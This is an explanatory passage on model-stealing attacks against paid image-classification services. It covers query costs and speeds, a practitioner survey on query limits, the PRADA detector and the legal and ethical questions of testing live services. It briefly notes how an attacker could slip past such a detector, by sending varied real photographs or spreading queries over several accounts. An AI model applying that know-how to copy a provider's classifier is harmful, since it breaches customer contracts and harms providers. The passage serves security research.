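Researchers can query a laboratory victim as often as their computers allow, while a live service charges for each answer. Chen and colleagues recorded the prices for labelling objects in photographs. In 2022, Google charged $15 for 10,000 queries, Microsoft $10 and Everypixel $6, the same as in 2020. At those prices, three typical query budgets would have cost:

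| Queries | Google | Microsoft | Everypixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (Stealix with ten classes) | $7.50 | $5 | $3 |
| 50,000 (a CIFAR-10 training set) | $75 | $50 | $30 |
| 20 million (DFME on CIFAR-10) | $30,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 |

Prices may have changed since then, but only a large increase would deter an attacker who needs just 5,000 answers. Price matters much more for DFME.

The sums leave out the costs the attacker may face in collecting images, running an image generator and training the copy. Failed attempts also use up queries. Truong and colleagues note that their figure of 20 million queries excludes those needed to tune the attack's settings, and that early experiments suggested the copy's accuracy was sensitive to those settings. The sums also leave out any free allowance or discount for large customers, which would lower the total.

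Research costs more than a single attack because it requires comparisons and repeated runs. Running DFME three times on Google's service would have cost $90,000 in 2022. This gives researchers a strong reason to use laboratory victims, and probably helps explain why those who test live services often report only one run.

According to Wu and colleagues, a live service is also slower, typically taking 0.5 to 2 seconds to answer a query, while a local model on a graphics processor can answer more than 100 queries per second. An attacker who waited for each answer before sending the next query would need between 42 minutes and three hours for 5,000 queries, but between four and fifteen months for 20 million. DFME works with 256 images at a time, so the attack could finish in less than two days if the service answered all 256 at once, which a provider might not allow.

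### How many queries outsiders can make

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry how many queries an outsider could send to their system. They compared the replies with the number of queries that 40 published model-stealing attacks needed.

| Number of queries | Practitioners whose system allows it | Attacks that need it |
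|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | About 15.5% | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 10 |
| Unlimited | About 15.5% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks need between 100 and 100,000 queries, but few systems have limits in that range. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often assumes unrealistic query numbers, since outsiders can usually make either very few queries or as many as they like.

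A system with a high query limit is also open to attacks that need fewer queries, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. An attack with 5,000 queries would be possible on every system that allows more than 100,000 queries or an unlimited number, and on some of those that allow 1,000 to 100,000, which together make up between 17% and 24% of the systems in the survey. For an attack with 20 million queries, the share falls only to 16% or 17%.

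Apart from the number of queries, an imitation attack depends on whether outsiders can both send inputs and see the outputs. About 35% of the practitioners said that outsiders could do both. Another 4% also gave outsiders access to the model itself, so an attacker would not need to imitate it.

The survey covers AI systems of every kind, many of which were probably never meant for public use. A company that charges per query has a reason to allow many queries. The services in the live tests are therefore more likely to belong to the unlimited group than an average system in the survey. The practitioners also answered in 2023, and Grosse and colleagues recruited them through personal contacts, social media and online communities, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

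The survey suggests that laboratory budgets are often far too generous for attacks on internal or restricted systems. For attacks on paid image services, price and detection may matter more than a fixed limit.

### Detecting suspicious queries

A provider can look for attackers among its customers. Juuti and colleagues designed a detector, PRADA, that examines each customer's successive queries. It raises an alarm if the distribution of those queries departs too far from the normal distribution (the bell curve) that the researchers found in honest use.

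The attacks of that time were quite easy to spot. In one of them, the attacker starts with a small set of real images and doubles it each round by adding a copy of every image with its pixels changed by a fixed amount, usually a tenth of the full range. Honest customers would rarely send a long series of images that differ from earlier ones so regularly. In another attack, a quarter of the queries are images made of random pixels.

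Juuti and colleagues report that PRADA detected every earlier attack they tested and raised no false alarms. This result applies to the attacks known in 2018, most of which sent artificial images. An attacker who sends randomly chosen photographs, as in Knockoff Nets, is much harder for this kind of detector to notice, because real customers also send varied photographs. An attacker might also avoid detection by dividing the queries among several accounts, since PRADA examines each customer separately.

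A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may also still raise many in service. By the rule of 3/N, a test on 300 honest customers with no false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 1%. If one customer in 10,000 were an attacker, a detector with that rate would flag about 100 honest customers for every attacker it caught. A provider would be unlikely to close all those accounts automatically, but it might examine them or slow down their queries.

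Laboratory tests without a detector overstate the success of conspicuous attacks and give little evidence of what providers do in practice. The researchers who attacked live services evidently finished their queries. This is weak evidence that providers don't intervene, because a researcher whose account was closed after 500 queries might have had nothing to publish.

### Whether to test live services

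Someone who attacks a live service is usually its customer and has accepted a contract, which can forbid copying the model or training a competing one on its answers. Providers can revise these contracts, so researchers need to check the version in force when they send their queries, as well as the law of their country. A scientific purpose does not automatically excuse a breach, and the provider may close the account or take legal action.

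Testing a live service also raises ethical concerns. A working copy of a commercial classifier could harm the provider if it leaked, and publishing the method in detail could help others make one. Researchers who test with faces or sexual images send pictures of real people to a company, often without those people's knowledge. Researchers can reduce these risks by sending no more queries than they need for the measurement, keeping the copy private and informing the provider before publication. They can also avoid copying anyone else's classifier by training their own victim on a provider's platform.

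Some questions don't require a live service. DeepAPI lets researchers send encoded images to a service on their own machines, which is enough to measure the effects of compression, rounding and resizing. It can also return only a label or the few most likely classes. HAPI's recorded answers can show how well a copy of a real service keeps matching it over time. Neither can show whether a provider would detect an attack, or how a new attack would perform on a model whose training data only the company knows.

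Researchers can't answer those questions from public reports of thefts either. An attacker pays for queries like any other customer and can then run the copy in private, so the provider may never notice. If it does notice, it may prefer not to tell its customers. The number of known cases would therefore be a poor measure of how often attackers succeed.

The main argument for testing live services, despite the difficulties, is that customers and providers would otherwise have to rely on laboratory results, which have sometimes been wrong. Some involved pixel values that no file can contain, and others involved query-saving methods that stopped working on commercial emotion services. Researchers can keep the live part small by first testing the attack on a local service that accepts only image files and returns answers in the provider's format. A final check with 5,000 live queries would have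 cost less than $10 at any of the three providers' 2022 prices.
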